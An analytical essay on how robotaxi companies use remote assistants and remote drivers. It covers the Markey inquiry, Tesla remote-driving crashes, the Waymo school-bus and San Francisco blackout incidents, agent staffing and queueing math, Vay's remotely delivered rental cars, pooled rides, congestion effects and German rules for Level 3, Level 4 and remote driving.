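Motional, a robotaxi developer, describes a typical request in its letter to Markey. A car comes across unfamiliar traffic controls in a pick-up area, stops, and sends its remote staff a proposed plan and a view of the scene. The agent can approve the plan or suggest another, such as two lane changes in a row to get around the blocked area. The car's software then checks the suggestion against current road conditions and doesn't follow it if something is in the way.

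Motional's agents see only what the outside cameras and sensors pick up. Zoox's staff, whom the company calls tacticians, can also hear audio from the car's microphones and see the car's next planned actions.

Waymo's agents handle requests that range from checking whether a car is clean to suggesting a path around an obstacle, and they need a separate certificate for each type. In one case that Waymo filmed, the car waited to follow a suggested path because a cyclist was about to enter it. Once the road was clear, the car backed up to make room, and the agent suggested that it rejoin the traffic.

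Waymo adds in its letter that a car may request advice even when it could proceed confidently, and that the car resolves most requests itself before an agent answers. But some requests delay the car. In a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates robotaxi services in the state, Waymo (2026) explains that a car that requests advice about an unlit traffic light waits until an agent responds.

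### Where Tesla differs from Waymo and Zoox

Waymo and Zoox both leave steering, braking and accelerating to the car. Waymo has one tool that comes close to remote driving. If a car has stopped on a fast road in the lane beside the shoulder, a specially trained agent can move it onto the shoulder at 2 mph (3 km/h), with the steering at fixed angles. Waymo told Markey in February 2026 that nobody had ever used the tool outside training.

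Tesla's operators start by giving similar help. They can change the car's path or destination, restart its systems, or move it a short distance forward or back. If nothing else works, they can drive it. According to Tesla's letter, they can take control only at 2 mph or less, after the software has checked the connection, and the car then can't exceed 10 mph (16 km/h). Those limits are sensible, since a half-second delay at 10 mph adds only about 2 m to the stopping distance.

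Tesla's remote drivers have still hit things. Electrek's *Tesla remote operator crashed a ‘Robotaxi’ in Houston, NHTSA data shows* (2026) describes three cases from the company's federal crash reports:

- **July 2025:** a car in Austin wouldn't move forward. The remote driver accelerated, turned left, mounted a curb and hit a metal fence at 8 mph (13 km/h).
- **January 2026:** a remote driver took over another car in Austin and drove it into a construction barricade at 9 mph (14 km/h).
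- **May 2026:** a car in Houston had stopped on a dead-end street. The remote driver took it onto a grassy slope and hit a hidden tree stump at 2 mph.

The first two cars had a safety monitor on board but no passengers, according to Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis*. The Houston crash caused only minor damage.

*Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), from a blog very critical of Tesla, reports five such crashes by late November. In four of them, the car had stopped or couldn't continue before the remote driver took over. Motorhead found no crash with a remote driver in control among more than 2,700 reports from Waymo and Zoox.

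Every remote intervention in Tesla's crash reports ended in a collision, as Electrek points out, because companies file these reports only after a crash. Calculating a crash rate would require knowing how often Tesla's staff take control and how far they drive, and Tesla publishes neither figure.

The five crashes show that a remote driver can miss a curb or a stump even at walking or cycling speed. If remote drivers had taken control 10,000 times and driven 50 m each time, that would be five crashes in 500 km, a very high rate for ordinary driving. But they take over when a car is already stuck in an awkward place, where people behind the wheel also scrape things and rarely report it.

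### What the companies told Markey

In February 2026 Markey sent Tesla, Waymo, Zoox and four other companies 14 questions about their remote staff. Some of the companies that refused to disclose how often people help the cars explained why. May Mobility, which runs driverless shuttles, argued that the figures could mislead because the industry has no standard way of counting. Waymo called its figures trade secrets and argued that a raw count means little because the cars settle most of their questions by themselves.

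Waymo's objection is reasonable, because a car that requests advice as a precaution would look more dependent on remote help than it is. But Markey also asked what share of the sessions changed the car's driving plan, and that figure would have resolved the objection.

Motional disclosed a little more about the kind of help its cars need. Unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90% of its remote sessions in 2022 but about 6% by March 2026. That suggests the software improved, although these percentages don't show whether the total number of sessions fell.

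The companies gave more detail about delay. Markey's office collected these one-way figures:

| Company | Typical delay | Worst case | Can remote staff drive the car? |
|---|---|---|---|
| May Mobility | 100–140 ms | 500 ms | No |
| Waymo, agents in the US | 150 ms | Not reported | No |
| Waymo, agents abroad | 250 ms | Not reported | No |
| Nuro | 200 ms | Not reported | No |
| Motional | 300 ms to the agent, 80 ms back | Not reported | No |
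| Zoox | Not reported | 333 ms | No |
| Aurora | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | No |
| Tesla | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Yes, up to 10 mph |

Markey's office considers this range a serious risk and cites research suggesting that a 300 ms delay can make remote driving dangerous, but it concedes that nobody has established what delay would make remote assistance dangerous. Waymo's agents abroad have an extra delay of 100 ms each way, which is small compared with the several seconds needed to read and answer a request.

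Zoox replies that its cars don't need a timely answer to avoid a collision, and would ignore advice that no longer fits the scene. Interiano makes a similar claim for Aurora's trucks, which are designed to make a safe maneuver, such as pulling off the freeway, if nobody answers. In these designs, a slow answer delays the vehicle but shouldn't put anyone in danger, although that claim is weaker for a car that waits in the middle of traffic.

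Markey's office also objects to Waymo's use of agents in the Philippines, who make up about half of the total. They need a Philippine driver's license but not an American one, and the office argues that road rules differ between countries. Waymo replies that it trains them on local American rules, retrains all its agents every six months and gives the most complex tasks only to staff in the United States. The office also worries about cybersecurity, since a center abroad may be subject to foreign laws.

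### The school bus in Austin

All seven companies assured Markey that their cars would ignore dangerous advice. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account of a Waymo car following such advice.

Just before 8 a.m. on January 12, 2026, a school bus stopped to pick up children in Austin, Texas, with its red lights flashing and stop arms out. An empty Waymo car coming the other way stopped, as Texas law requires, and was the first vehicle to do so. The car then sent its remote staff the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent answered "No," and the car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus illegally, but there was no crash.

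The human's answer caused the car to reverse a correct decision. Waymo's assurance applies better to some kinds of advice than to others. If an agent suggests a path, the software can compare it with what the sensors detect and wait for a cyclist to pass. But the car asked about the bus because its software was uncertain, so it had little basis for overruling the answer.

The NTSB hasn't determined the cause. Markey's office asks whether the agent had an American license and whether a long delay had made the picture out of date, but a simple human mistake seems more likely. The agent worked in Novi, Michigan, so Waymo's use of staff abroad wasn't the problem. The car was standing still near a stopped bus, so a delay of a fraction of a second would hardly have changed the picture.

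Waymo could reduce this risk by having a second agent confirm any answer that would let a car pass a possible school bus. The check would take a few seconds, and a wrong answer could kill a child. The NTSB is also investigating a Waymo car that passed another Austin school bus on March 25, according to Talk 1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle*.

### How many cars an agent can serve

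In February 2026, Waymo had roughly 70 agents on duty, one for every 43 cars. That ratio overstates how many active cars each agent supports, because some of the cars are always charging or parked.

The distance driven gives a better estimate. Waymo said its cars drove more than 4 million miles (6.4 million km) a week. At 24 km/h, the speed assumed for city streets on the example trip, an average of about 1,600 cars would have been moving at once, or 23 for each agent.

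Driving those 1,600 cars remotely would take 1,600 people at desks on average, and more at busy times. Staffing one desk around the clock takes 4.2 people working 40 hours a week, so the company would need at least 6,700 remote drivers. Keeping 70 assistants on duty takes about 300 people.

Waymo won't disclose how much help its cars get, but these numbers put an upper limit on it. Seventy agents on duty at all times work 11,760 hours a week. Waymo gave more than 400,000 rides a week at the time, which leaves an average of at most 106 seconds of agent time per ride, including any help for cars on their way to the next passenger. The true figure must be lower, because agents also wait between requests. If Waymo's staffing figure is right, its agents couldn't be secretly driving the cars for most of the ride.

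### What happens when requests pile up

An average of 23 cars per agent works only if the requests are spread out. In a hypothetical fleet of 1,000 cars, each car sends one request every two hours, and each request takes one of 12 agents 60 seconds to handle. The example is fairly cautious, because 60 seconds is longer than Waymo's "matter of seconds."

The fleet sends 500 requests an hour, or 8.33 a minute. Since each request takes a minute, 8.33 agents are busy on average and 3.67 are free. But requests arrive at random, so sometimes all 12 agents are busy and a car has to wait. The Erlang C formula, which call centers use to plan their staffing, gives the chance of this:

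P(wait) = *X* ÷ (*X* + *Y*)

Here *X* = (*a*^*c* ÷ *c*!) × *c* ÷ (*c* − *a*), where *a* is the average number of busy agents and *c* is the number on duty. *Y* is the sum of *a*^*k* ÷ *k*! for every *k* from 0 to *c* − 1. With *a* = 8.33 and *c* = 12, about 18% of requests wait. The average wait over all requests is P(wait) × 60 s ÷ (*c* − *a*), or about 3 seconds.

The wait stays short until the agents are nearly all busy, and then it grows very quickly:

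| Requests per hour | Share that wait | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 18% | 3 s |
| 625 | 54% | 21 s |
| 700 | 89% | 2 min 40 s |
| 720 or more | Nearly all | Keeps growing |

Twelve agents can answer at most 720 requests an hour, so a 44% rise in requests would overwhelm them. If a power cut raised requests tenfold, about 83 would arrive every minute and the agents would answer 12. In this model, the queue would grow by about 71 a minute, without limit.

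A real queue can't get longer than the fleet, because a waiting car doesn't send new requests, but most of the fleet can still end up waiting. If every car needs an answer after 12 minutes of driving, and the agents release only 12 cars a minute, about 144 cars are driving at any time. The other 856 are standing still, and each waits about 70 minutes for an agent.

Handling the tenfold surge as smoothly as normal traffic would take about 94 agents, nearly eight times the usual number. Most of them would have nothing to do on an ordinary day. A company with cars in many cities can share agents among them, since a power cut usually affects only one city at a time.

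By the formula, if the fleet grew to 10,000 cars with the usual rate of requests, it would also need about 94 agents. That is one for every 106 cars, compared with one for every 83 in the smaller fleet. Large fleets need proportionally fewer agents because their requests even out, and better software would reduce the number further.

### San Francisco's power cut

Waymo's agents were overloaded on December 20, 2025, after a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes send an agent a request to confirm that it is safe to go. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day and had no notable trouble in the first few hours.

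Waymo began calling cars back at about 3 p.m. because its own facilities had lost power. At about 5 p.m., requests rose far above normal. Agents took longer to answer, and some cars stood at dark intersections while traffic built up around them. Waymo suspended rides at about 5:55 p.m. and stepped up efforts to park its cars or call them back to their depots.

Waymo counted 829 cars in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m., and 1,593 stops of at least two minutes. After more than 96% of the stops, the car drove on by itself, and after the others, people had to retrieve it. Waymo says ordinary congestion caused some of the stops. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, describes more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but it appears to have mistaken the number of stops for the number of cars.

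SFCTA reports that at least three Waymo cars hindered emergency services, delaying an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires. According to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026), a Waymo representative had told the state commission about a "small number of instances." Three is a small number for 829 cars, but the consequences were serious.

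City staff who needed to get a car moved also had trouble reaching Waymo. They called its hotline for first responders 31 times, and one of them spent 53 minutes on hold, according to The Voice of San Francisco.

A shortage of agents may not be the whole explanation. Suppose the cars made all 7,000 crossings in the six hours before the suspension, asked about every one, and needed 60 seconds of an agent's time per request. That would keep only about 19 agents busy on average, and Waymo had about 70 on duty two months later. The requests were concentrated in the evening and the agents had other cities to serve, but each answer may also have taken much longer than usual, or few agents may have had the right certificate.

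The queue of requests may also have been poorly managed. Smith, a legal scholar who studies automated driving, speculates in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that a bad system for sorting and assigning requests could cause longer delays than the shortage of agents alone. Smith also noticed robotaxis blocking one another. An agent who helps a car at the back of such a jam achieves nothing until someone helps the car at the front. Koopman told Fortune (2025) that the problem looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software.

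Waymo has responded mainly by reducing the number of requests its cars make. According to Wang (2026), *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*, the company can now tell its cars that a whole region has lost power, so that they cross dark intersections without asking for advice. An alert also warns the company when requests about dark signals suddenly increase.

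The fix should keep the queue short, but it removes a safety check when intersections are most chaotic. Waymo introduced the check out of caution when its service was new, and its cars' record of crossing dark signals suggests that they can often manage without it. Waymo hasn't published how often an agent's answer prevented a mistake, so it's unclear how much safety the check added.

Zoox monitors how busy its tacticians are and takes cars out of service if there are too many requests. Passengers then wait longer for a ride, but fewer cars can get stuck. The approach works best if the company acts early, since it can't simply withdraw a car that is already waiting at an intersection.

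A remotely driven fleet would have had no such queue, because every moving car has its own driver, who could have decided when to cross each dark intersection. But those drivers would have needed a working mobile network, and a power cut can disable cell towers too.

### Does remote help make the cars remotely driven?

Critics can argue that a car isn't really driverless if it can't get through an intersection without a person's permission. Smith makes this argument most precisely, saying that a car is arguably Level 3 if it pauses in a live traffic lane, where a human driver wouldn't, and waits there for help. SAE's standard sets no minimum for how safe a car's stopping place has to be, and he has spent years trying to add one. Koopman's argument about traffic lights supports the same criticism, because an agent who tells a car whether a school bus has its lights on is doing part of the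 driving task.

Waymo says its agents have no role in steering, braking or avoiding collisions. If the connection fails, the car can keep driving until it finds a place to pull over. The testing organization TÜV SÜD audited the program in 2025 and confirmed that Waymo's practices fit the industry's guidance on remote assistance. The audit supports Waymo's description of the work, but it includes no public figures on how often the cars need help.

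Waymo has the better case on the narrow question of who drives. A person who has at most 106 seconds per ride and can't steer isn't the driver in any ordinary sense, even if one wrong answer can cause a serious mistake. Zoox's cars work in much the same way, but the company hasn't published enough staffing data for the same calculation. Remote operators drive Tesla's cars for short stretches at low speed, but the company won't disclose how often, so outsiders can't tell how much its service depends on remote driving.

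The critics are right that the service depends on people. A Waymo car can drive without help for most of a trip, but if nobody answered the fleet's requests, its cars would gradually come to a halt, probably in inconvenient places. Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) reports that Missy Cummings, who studies automated vehicles at George Mason University, argued that the power cut showed the need to regulate how companies use remote assistance.

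Remote staffing is easily sufficient in ordinary operation, so a city should concentrate on the days when it may not be. It could ask each company how long the slowest 1% of requests wait, how many extra agents can start work within half an hour, and what a car does in a traffic lane when nobody answers. Waymo declined to tell San Francisco's supervisors its ratio of remote staff to cars or when it would have more capacity.

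## Choosing the service: delivered rental cars, ride-hailing or pooled rides

A company with enough remote staff must still choose whether to deliver a car for the customer to drive, carry the customer as a taxi does, or pick up several customers going the same way. Remote driving suits delivery best because the customer does most of the driving.

### Why fleets come before private cars

Someone who buys a car expects it to work everywhere, including on an unlit lane in the rain. A fleet operator can decline such trips, keep its cars to streets it has mapped, send a human driver where the system can't go, and clean and repair the cars' sensors at a depot. In Las Vegas, Uber's app already sends driverless cars to some passengers and human drivers to others.

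A fleet also spreads the cost of equipment over far more kilometers. Suppose the extra hardware costs $20,000 and lasts five years. An owner who drives 15,000 km a year pays about 27 cents per kilometer for it. For a taxi that covers 200 km a day, the hardware costs between 5 and 6 cents per kilometer, or 11 cents per kilometer driven with a passenger if the taxi runs empty for half that distance.

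Highway automation depends less on fleets. Carmakers can sell it to private owners because access-controlled highways are similar from place to place, and the owner drives everywhere else.

### A rental car that a remote driver delivers

Vay's customers order a car in an app, and a remote driver brings it to them with nobody inside. According to Vay's *Help & FAQ 2*, the remote driver welcomes the customer and then disconnects completely. The customer can drive the car anywhere for up to 12 hours. To end the rental, they park it in the service area themselves or call a remote driver, who tells them when to get out and then drives the car away.

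A delivered rental car service avoids most of the weaknesses of remote driving. The remote driver stays on city streets, and the customer drives any highway section. If the connection fails during a delivery, the stopped car can still endanger other people, but it has no passenger to injure or strand. The remote driver can also take a longer route to avoid a street with poor coverage, which makes the delivery only slightly late.

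Vay's *Our service* lists a price of 35 cents a minute for driving and 5 cents a minute while the car is parked, including charging and insurance. At that driving rate, the 21-minute example trip would cost $7.35. Autonomous Vehicle International reported launch prices of 30 and 3 cents. 96.3 KKLZ (2025) describes real trips that cost $5.25 for 5 miles (8 km) from the university to Chinatown and about $32 for a round trip to Hoover Dam with a stop.

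Vay promises a refund if a trip isn't at least 50% cheaper than a comparable ride-hailing trip. But the customer has to drive instead of reading or sleeping on the way, and may have to pay for up to $1,000 of damage to the car. The rental is most attractive for trips with a stop in the middle. Vay's chief executive told 105.7 Maxima that many customers use the cars for errands and leave them outside the supermarket. Two 21-minute drives with 45 minutes of parking in between cost $16.95, and the customer doesn't need to order a second car to get home.

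Vay's service is growing quickly from a small base. Vay (2025) reported 17,000 trips in its first 18 months in Las Vegas. Vay (2026) reported 175 cars and more than 60,000 rides by the end of April 2026, and a company newsletter that summer reported more than 100,000 rides. If Vay counted the same way each time, its customers were making roughly 450 to 750 trips a day by that summer, or about 2.5 to 4 per car. Waymo's cars average about 18 rides a day, though a Vay rental can last for hours.

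Even 100,000 trips without an injury crash would be too few to show that Vay is as safe as ordinary drivers.

According to the investment research site Sacra, the service area covered 45 square miles (117 km²) when Vay had completed about 17,000 trips. Vay has since added parts of the northeast, northwest and west of the city.

### Kia's trial in South Korea

Kia is testing the same kind of service in Pangyo, a technology district south of Seoul. *기아, 판교서 PV5 원격 운전 카셰어링 실증…연말까지 운영* (김, 2026) reports that the trial began on October 15, 2026 and will run until the end of the year. Only employees of companies in one business park can book a PV5, Kia's electric van, through an app. A remote driver brings the van to them, they drive it and park it where they like, and a remote driver returns it to the depot.

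Kia supplies the vans and leads the project, the start-up SUM developed the remote-driving system, and MobiOps runs the service. The partners use three mobile connections at once in case one fails, and have a team ready to go to a stranded van. They plan to expand in 2027 and then offer the service commercially. They haven't announced a fleet size or a price, so it's hard to compare the trial with Vay's business.

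Remote delivery may suit business customers better than the public. Their trips are more predictable, and Kia expects companies to save on car ownership and parking. 김 (2026), in *기아, 판교서 PV5 원격운전 카셰어링 시범 서비스…2027년 상용화*, adds that remote driving costs less than full automation because it can use ordinary vehicles and existing networks. The equipment probably does cost less, but the company also has to pay the remote drivers.

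An earlier test by Kia and its partners covered 1,000 km on Jeju Island, according to Asia Business Daily's *1,000 km of Remote Driving Demonstrated in Jeju*. That distance is too short to show much about safety.

### How many trips one remote driver can serve

If it takes 8 minutes to deliver a car and 8 minutes to take it away, each rental uses 16 minutes of a remote driver's time, so one driver can serve 60 ÷ 16 = 3.75 rentals an hour. These times are reasonable for Las Vegas, where Vay reports an average wait of under 10 minutes.

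A remotely driven taxi also needs 8 minutes to reach the passenger, but the remote driver then has to drive the 21-minute trip. That makes 29 minutes, or about two trips an hour. A driver in the car would need the same 29 minutes, plus any wait for the next passenger. Remote driving saves only that wait, because the remote driver can switch to another car as soon as the passenger gets out.

The table compares these services at an assumed labor cost of $25 an hour. The figures are based on every worker except the ordinary taxi driver going straight from one job to the next, which no real company could achieve.

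| Service | Driver's time per trip | Trips per hour | Labor per trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rental, delivered and removed | 16 min | 3.75 | $6.67 |
| Rental, taken straight to the next customer | 8 min | 7.5 | $3.33 |
| Remotely driven taxi, using the highway | 29 min | 2.1 | $12.08 |
| Remotely driven taxi, streets only | 48 min | 1.25 | $20.00 |
| Ordinary taxi, with 10 minutes of waiting | 39 min | 1.5 | $16.25 |

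The row for a remotely driven taxi on the highway is optimistic because no evidence supports remote driving at 100 km/h. If the taxi must stay on city streets, it costs more in labor than an ordinary taxi that can use the highway. For comparison, Waymo's remote assistants spend at most 106 seconds on each ride, which would cost 74 cents at the same wage.

A delivered rental's advantage over a taxi grows with the length of the trip. The rental takes the same 16 minutes of a remote driver's time whether the customer drives across town or spends the day at the Grand Canyon, while a taxi needs its driver for the whole trip.

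Short rentals are hard to make profitable. At Vay's prices, the example trip brings in $7.35, and delivering and removing the car would cost $6.67 in labor alone. The company would lose money on the $5.25 trip to Chinatown. This helps explain why it would want to take each car directly from one customer to the next, which heise's *Remote-controlled cars allowed to drive on public roads* describes as the ideal. Vay also lets customers pick up a parked car themselves, which requires no remote driver.

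At 500 trips a day, with remote driving available from 6:30 a.m. to 10 p.m., about nine remote drivers would be busy on average, or one for every 20 cars in the fleet. So Vay can meet the staffing test that a remotely driven taxi fails, but only because its customers drive the cars themselves. It therefore fails the test that nobody in the car should have to drive.

### Four services in one city

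Las Vegas is the best place to compare these services, because Vay and three driverless taxi companies operate there. Zoox began charging fares on August 10, 2026, Waymo opened to the public in September, and Motional removed its safety drivers on December 2.

| | Who can use it | Where | Price | What remote staff do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vay | Licensed drivers aged 18 or over | Customers can drive anywhere but must end the rental in the service area | 35 cents a minute, 5 cents parked | Drive the empty car |
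| Zoox | Passengers, no license needed | Set stops at resorts, plus the airport | Base fee plus distance and time | Advise the car |
| Waymo | Passengers, no license needed | The Strip and nearby districts | Quoted in the app | Advise the car |
| Motional | Uber passengers, no license needed | Set points on the Strip, downtown and at Town Square | Same as a human-driven Uber | Advise the car |

Driverless taxis don't seem to be cheaper for passengers yet. Zoox sets its fares against the "comfort" class of ordinary ride-hailing, according to 中财网's *Zoox拉斯维加斯Robotaxi 8月10日启动收费服务* (2026), and fixes the price before the passenger books. Carscoops' *Zoox Robotaxi Skips The Human Driver* (2026) warns that a Zoox ride could cost more than an Uber. Motional's cars carry no surcharge or discount, according to Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Motional goes fully driverless on Uber in Las Vegas* (2026). For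 now, the cheapest of the four services is probably the delivered rental car, which the customer drives.

The taxis also cover less ground. Popa gives Waymo's area as "nearly 24 miles" (presumably square miles, or about 62 km²). If that area were a square, its sides would be just under 8 km long, and even a corner-to-corner trip along a street grid would be slightly shorter than the 16 km example trip. Zoox stops at only a few resorts, and *Zoox Ride in Las Vegas from Aria to Wynn on 09/05/2026* (Herger, 2026) reports that demand was high and the app kept showing no cars available. Zoox also serves the airport (Fox Business, *Zoox launches robotaxi service at Las Vegas airport*, 2026), while Motional doesn't yet.

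Vay has stricter rules about who can use it. Customers need a clean driving record, and only the account holder may drive. Customers under 21 must have held a license for two years and can't start a trip between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m. Vay offers hospitality workers discounts through a staffing company, but a worker who finishes a shift on the Strip at 2 a.m. can't have a car delivered and has to walk to a parked one. A tourist who has been drinking can't use Vay but can take a driverless taxi.

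The ranking is reversed for a family going to Hoover Dam, because none of the three taxi areas extends that far and a taxi would also have to wait or come back for them. Vay and the taxis therefore compete for some trips along the Strip but otherwise serve different needs.

The taxi fleets have permission to grow. Zoox's federal exemption allows up to 2,500 cars without a steering wheel over two years. Modern Robotics & A.I. reports that Nevada has approved permits for up to 7,000 robotaxis in the county that includes Las Vegas, although industry sources don't expect any company to reach that number in 2027. If the taxis become cheap and easy to find, Vay could lose many of its short trips, which are its least profitable.

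### How pooled rides work

A pooled service carries people with separate bookings in the same vehicle. Its software starts from two limits, such as a wait of at most 5 minutes and an arrival at most 7 minutes later than on a direct trip. When a request comes in, it works through these steps:

1. Find the vehicles that could reach the new passenger in time.
2. For each one, try the new pick-up and drop-off at every point in its planned route.
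3. Reject any route that would make someone on board too late.
4. Choose the route that adds the least driving.

For instance, a van is taking one passenger on the 21-minute example trip when a neighbor asks to go to almost the same place. Picking up and dropping off the neighbor delays the first passenger by 4 minutes, but the two trips need only one van.

Alonso-Mora and colleagues tested a more advanced method on about 3 million New York taxi rides in *On-demand high-capacity ride-sharing via dynamic trip-vehicle assignment* (2017). Their software considered many requests together and looked for the best overall assignment of trips to cars. In the simulation, 3,000 four-seat cars could serve 98% of the demand that New York met with more than 13,000 taxis. Passengers waited 2.8 minutes on average and arrived 3.5 minutes later than on a direct trip.

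New York is close to the best case because so many people there want similar trips at the same time. The simulation also assumed that every passenger would share. In practice, many people pay more to ride alone, which makes good matches harder to find for those who do share.

Passengers are more likely to find a match where requests are denser. If compatible requests arrive at random and the software can wait 5 minutes for one, the chance of a match is 1 − e^(−5*r*), where *r* is the number of compatible requests per minute. This means 22% of passengers find a match when a compatible request arrives every 20 minutes on average, and 63% when one arrives every 5 minutes.

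Kutsuplus, a pooled minibus service in Helsinki with human drivers, had this problem. The city's transport authority started it in 2012 and closed it at the end of 2015, when it had 15 vehicles. A larger fleet would have allowed better matches, but it would also have needed a larger subsidy before the service became efficient.

Pooling would help a remotely driven taxi more than a driverless one, because it divides the driver's time among the passengers. If two passengers shared the example trip, the driver would spend 8 minutes getting the van to them, 21 on the trip and 4 on the detour. That is 16.5 minutes per passenger, about the same as for a delivered rental. But the van would be carrying passengers when the connection failed, and it would still have to travel on the highway.

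### Driverless shuttles in Europe

European cities have tried to automate shared transport for about a decade. The small shuttles that many towns tested in the late 2010s mostly followed short, fixed routes at less than 20 km/h, with an attendant on board. They carried people without a driver at the wheel, but operators still had to pay the attendant, and the shuttles were often barely faster than a bicycle.

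Newer projects use cars and vans that can keep up with city traffic. *Autonomes Fahren im ÖPNV* (Kugoth, 2026) describes a Berlin start-up that makes a Hyundai Ioniq 5 self-driving by adding a roof kit with sensors, cameras and computers. Its cars already drive in Tallinn, Estonia, without safety drivers. Pilots with buses that passengers book on demand are planned in the German states of Saxony-Anhalt and Brandenburg.

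Volkswagen's subsidiary MOIA has been testing self-driving vans for pooled rides in Hamburg, and the vans still had safety drivers in 2025. London's only comparable service, from Uber and the British company Wayve, also has a driver in every car. Europe therefore has self-driving vehicles on the road but no pooled service whose results a city could compare with Waymo's.

On-call buses in the countryside seem a sensible place to start. Pooling will do little to cut costs there because few passengers will find someone to share with. On a bus that carries two people an hour, the driver's wage is spread over only those two, so removing the driver would save more per passenger than on a full city bus. But a small operator also has to pay for mapping, remote assistance and someone to fetch a stranded vehicle.

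### Empty driving and traffic

Every on-demand car has to reach its customer, so it drives farther than the customer's own car would have. Waymo's cars in California are empty for nearly half the distance they drive. If that share were 45%, a car would drive 1.8 km for every 1 km it carried someone.

Studies suggest that ordinary ride-hailing adds considerably to traffic. *Do transportation network companies decrease or increase congestion?* (Erhardt et al., 2019) found that weekday traffic delay in San Francisco rose by 62% between 2010 and 2016, and estimated that it would have risen by 22% without ride-hailing. *The impact of ride-hailing on vehicle miles traveled* (Henao and Marshall, 2019) used trips that Henao drove for Uber and Lyft around Denver. His car carried no passengers for 41% of the distance. The study estimated that ride-hailing led to about 84% more driving than there would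 have been without it, partly because some passengers would otherwise have walked, cycled or used public transport.

Both studies involved human drivers, who also drive home at the end of the day. A driverless fleet could avoid some driving without passengers by parking between trips, but its operator would have less reason to save time, since there is no driver to pay while a car circles the block.

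Pooling removes traffic only if enough people share. Let *p* be the average number of bookings on board while the vehicle is carrying anyone, *e* the share of its distance it drives empty, and *d* the length of its route compared with direct trips. If a share *s* of the passengers would otherwise have driven their own cars, the fleet adds no traffic when:

*p* ≥ *d* ÷ (*s* × (1 − *e*))

With detours of 15%, the break-even values are:

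| Share of distance driven empty | All passengers would have driven | Half would have driven |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.4 bookings | 2.9 bookings |
| 45% | 2.1 bookings | 4.2 bookings |

A service that draws half its passengers from buses and bicycles would therefore need nearly three bookings on board at a time, even with little empty driving. That is realistic for a minibus on a busy route but hard for a taxi.

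In practice, pooled services have done little to offset the driving that ride-hailing adds. In his 2018 report *The New Automobility*, Schaller estimated that private ride-hailing in American cities added 2.8 miles of driving for every mile it took off the road. The figure fell only to 2.6 when he included the pooled options that Uber and Lyft offered at the time.

In 2016, the International Transport Forum got a much better result in *Shared Mobility*, a simulation of Lisbon that replaced every car and bus trip with shared taxis and minibuses and kept the metro running. Traffic fell by 37% even at peak hours, and the shared fleet was only 3% of the number of cars in the city. The two results are compatible because Lisbon's simulated residents could not return to private cars. A city that wants the same effect would have to make driving or riding alone less attractive, for example by charging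 for empty kilometers and giving pooled vehicles priority on the road.

Delivered rentals also cause empty driving. An 8-minute delivery at 24 km/h covers 3.2 km, so delivering and removing the car adds 6.4 km to the 16 km example trip, making 29% of the total distance empty. On the 8 km trip to Chinatown, the empty share is 44%, about the same as Waymo's. Taking the car directly to the next customer halves the extra distance. Vay can reduce the time people spend looking for parking, but it hasn't published figures showing whether this makes up for the extra driving.

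### Who each route leaves out

| Route | Service it can support | Who can't use it |
|---|---|---|
| Remote driving | Delivered rental cars on streets with good coverage | Anyone who can't drive, or shouldn't at that moment |
| Highway automation with a driver on board | Private cars, rentals and taxis that still have a driver | Anyone who can't drive, unless somebody else does |
| Remote driving plus driverless highway travel | Freight, and shuttles with long highway sections | Most people making short city trips |
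| Driverless city cars | Ride-hailing and pooled rides | People outside the service area |

A company can combine delivered rentals with highway automation more easily than it can build a remotely driven taxi. Vay's cars already have cruise control and lane assistance, and a future rental car could have a Level 3 system that would let the customer look away from the road for part of a highway trip. Such a car still wouldn't help a 15-year-old or someone who has lost their license because of poor eyesight.

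Driverless taxis can carry both of those people if the company's rules allow it, but they have no driver to fold a wheelchair, carry a suitcase or help a frail passenger to the door. For passengers who need that help, a service like Uber's can send a human driver, provided that enough drivers keep working after driverless cars have taken the easy trips.

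## What the law requires of each route

A company needs permission to run any of these services, and the rules depend on who or what is driving. Germany is the clearest example because it has separate rules for each route. It legalized Level 3 automation in 2017 and Level 4 in 2021, and its regulation on remote driving took effect on December 1, 2025.

### Level 3 and Level 4 in Germany

A Level 3 car needs an approved system, which its owner can then use on any road it was designed for. *Autonomes Fahren* (Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages, 2026), a paper by the German parliament's research service, explains that the driver must take over when the car requests it or when the system is plainly no longer suited to the conditions. The car records when the system was on and when it issued takeover requests, so a court can check whether the driver took over too late.

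In Germany, a Level 4 car may drive only in an area that a state authority has approved. In place of a driver, the law requires a "technical supervisor," a person outside the car who can switch the system off or approve a maneuver. The car must check every maneuver the supervisor suggests and refuse any that would endanger people. American companies promise much the same about their remote assistants, but German law requires it.

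If a German driverless car loses its connection to its supervisor, it must perform a minimal risk maneuver. A large network failure would therefore stop a fleet of these cars as well as a remotely driven fleet, though the driverless cars would be better at finding somewhere safe to stop.

EU approval for Level 4 cars also limits fleet size. It covers only small series of up to 1,500 vehicles a year, so registering a fleet the size of Waymo's would take almost three years. According to Taylor Wessing (2026), the European Commission plans to allow unlimited series.

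Under EU rules, a Level 4 car that also has a driver's seat may switch between manual and automated driving only when it is standing still. If the authorities applied this rule to remote drivers, a service that combined driverless highway travel with remote driving on the streets would have to stop the car completely for every handover at a ramp.

### Approval for a remotely driven car

The official text of the remote driving regulation is Bundesgesetzblatt's *Verordnung über Ausnahmen von straßenverkehrsrechtlichen Vorschriften für ferngelenkte Kraftfahrzeuge* (2025). It puts most duties on the vehicle's keeper, the person or company that runs the car. The keeper must first apply to the Federal Motor Transport Authority (KBA) for an operating license. Each car needs its own license, but one application can cover any number of identical cars.

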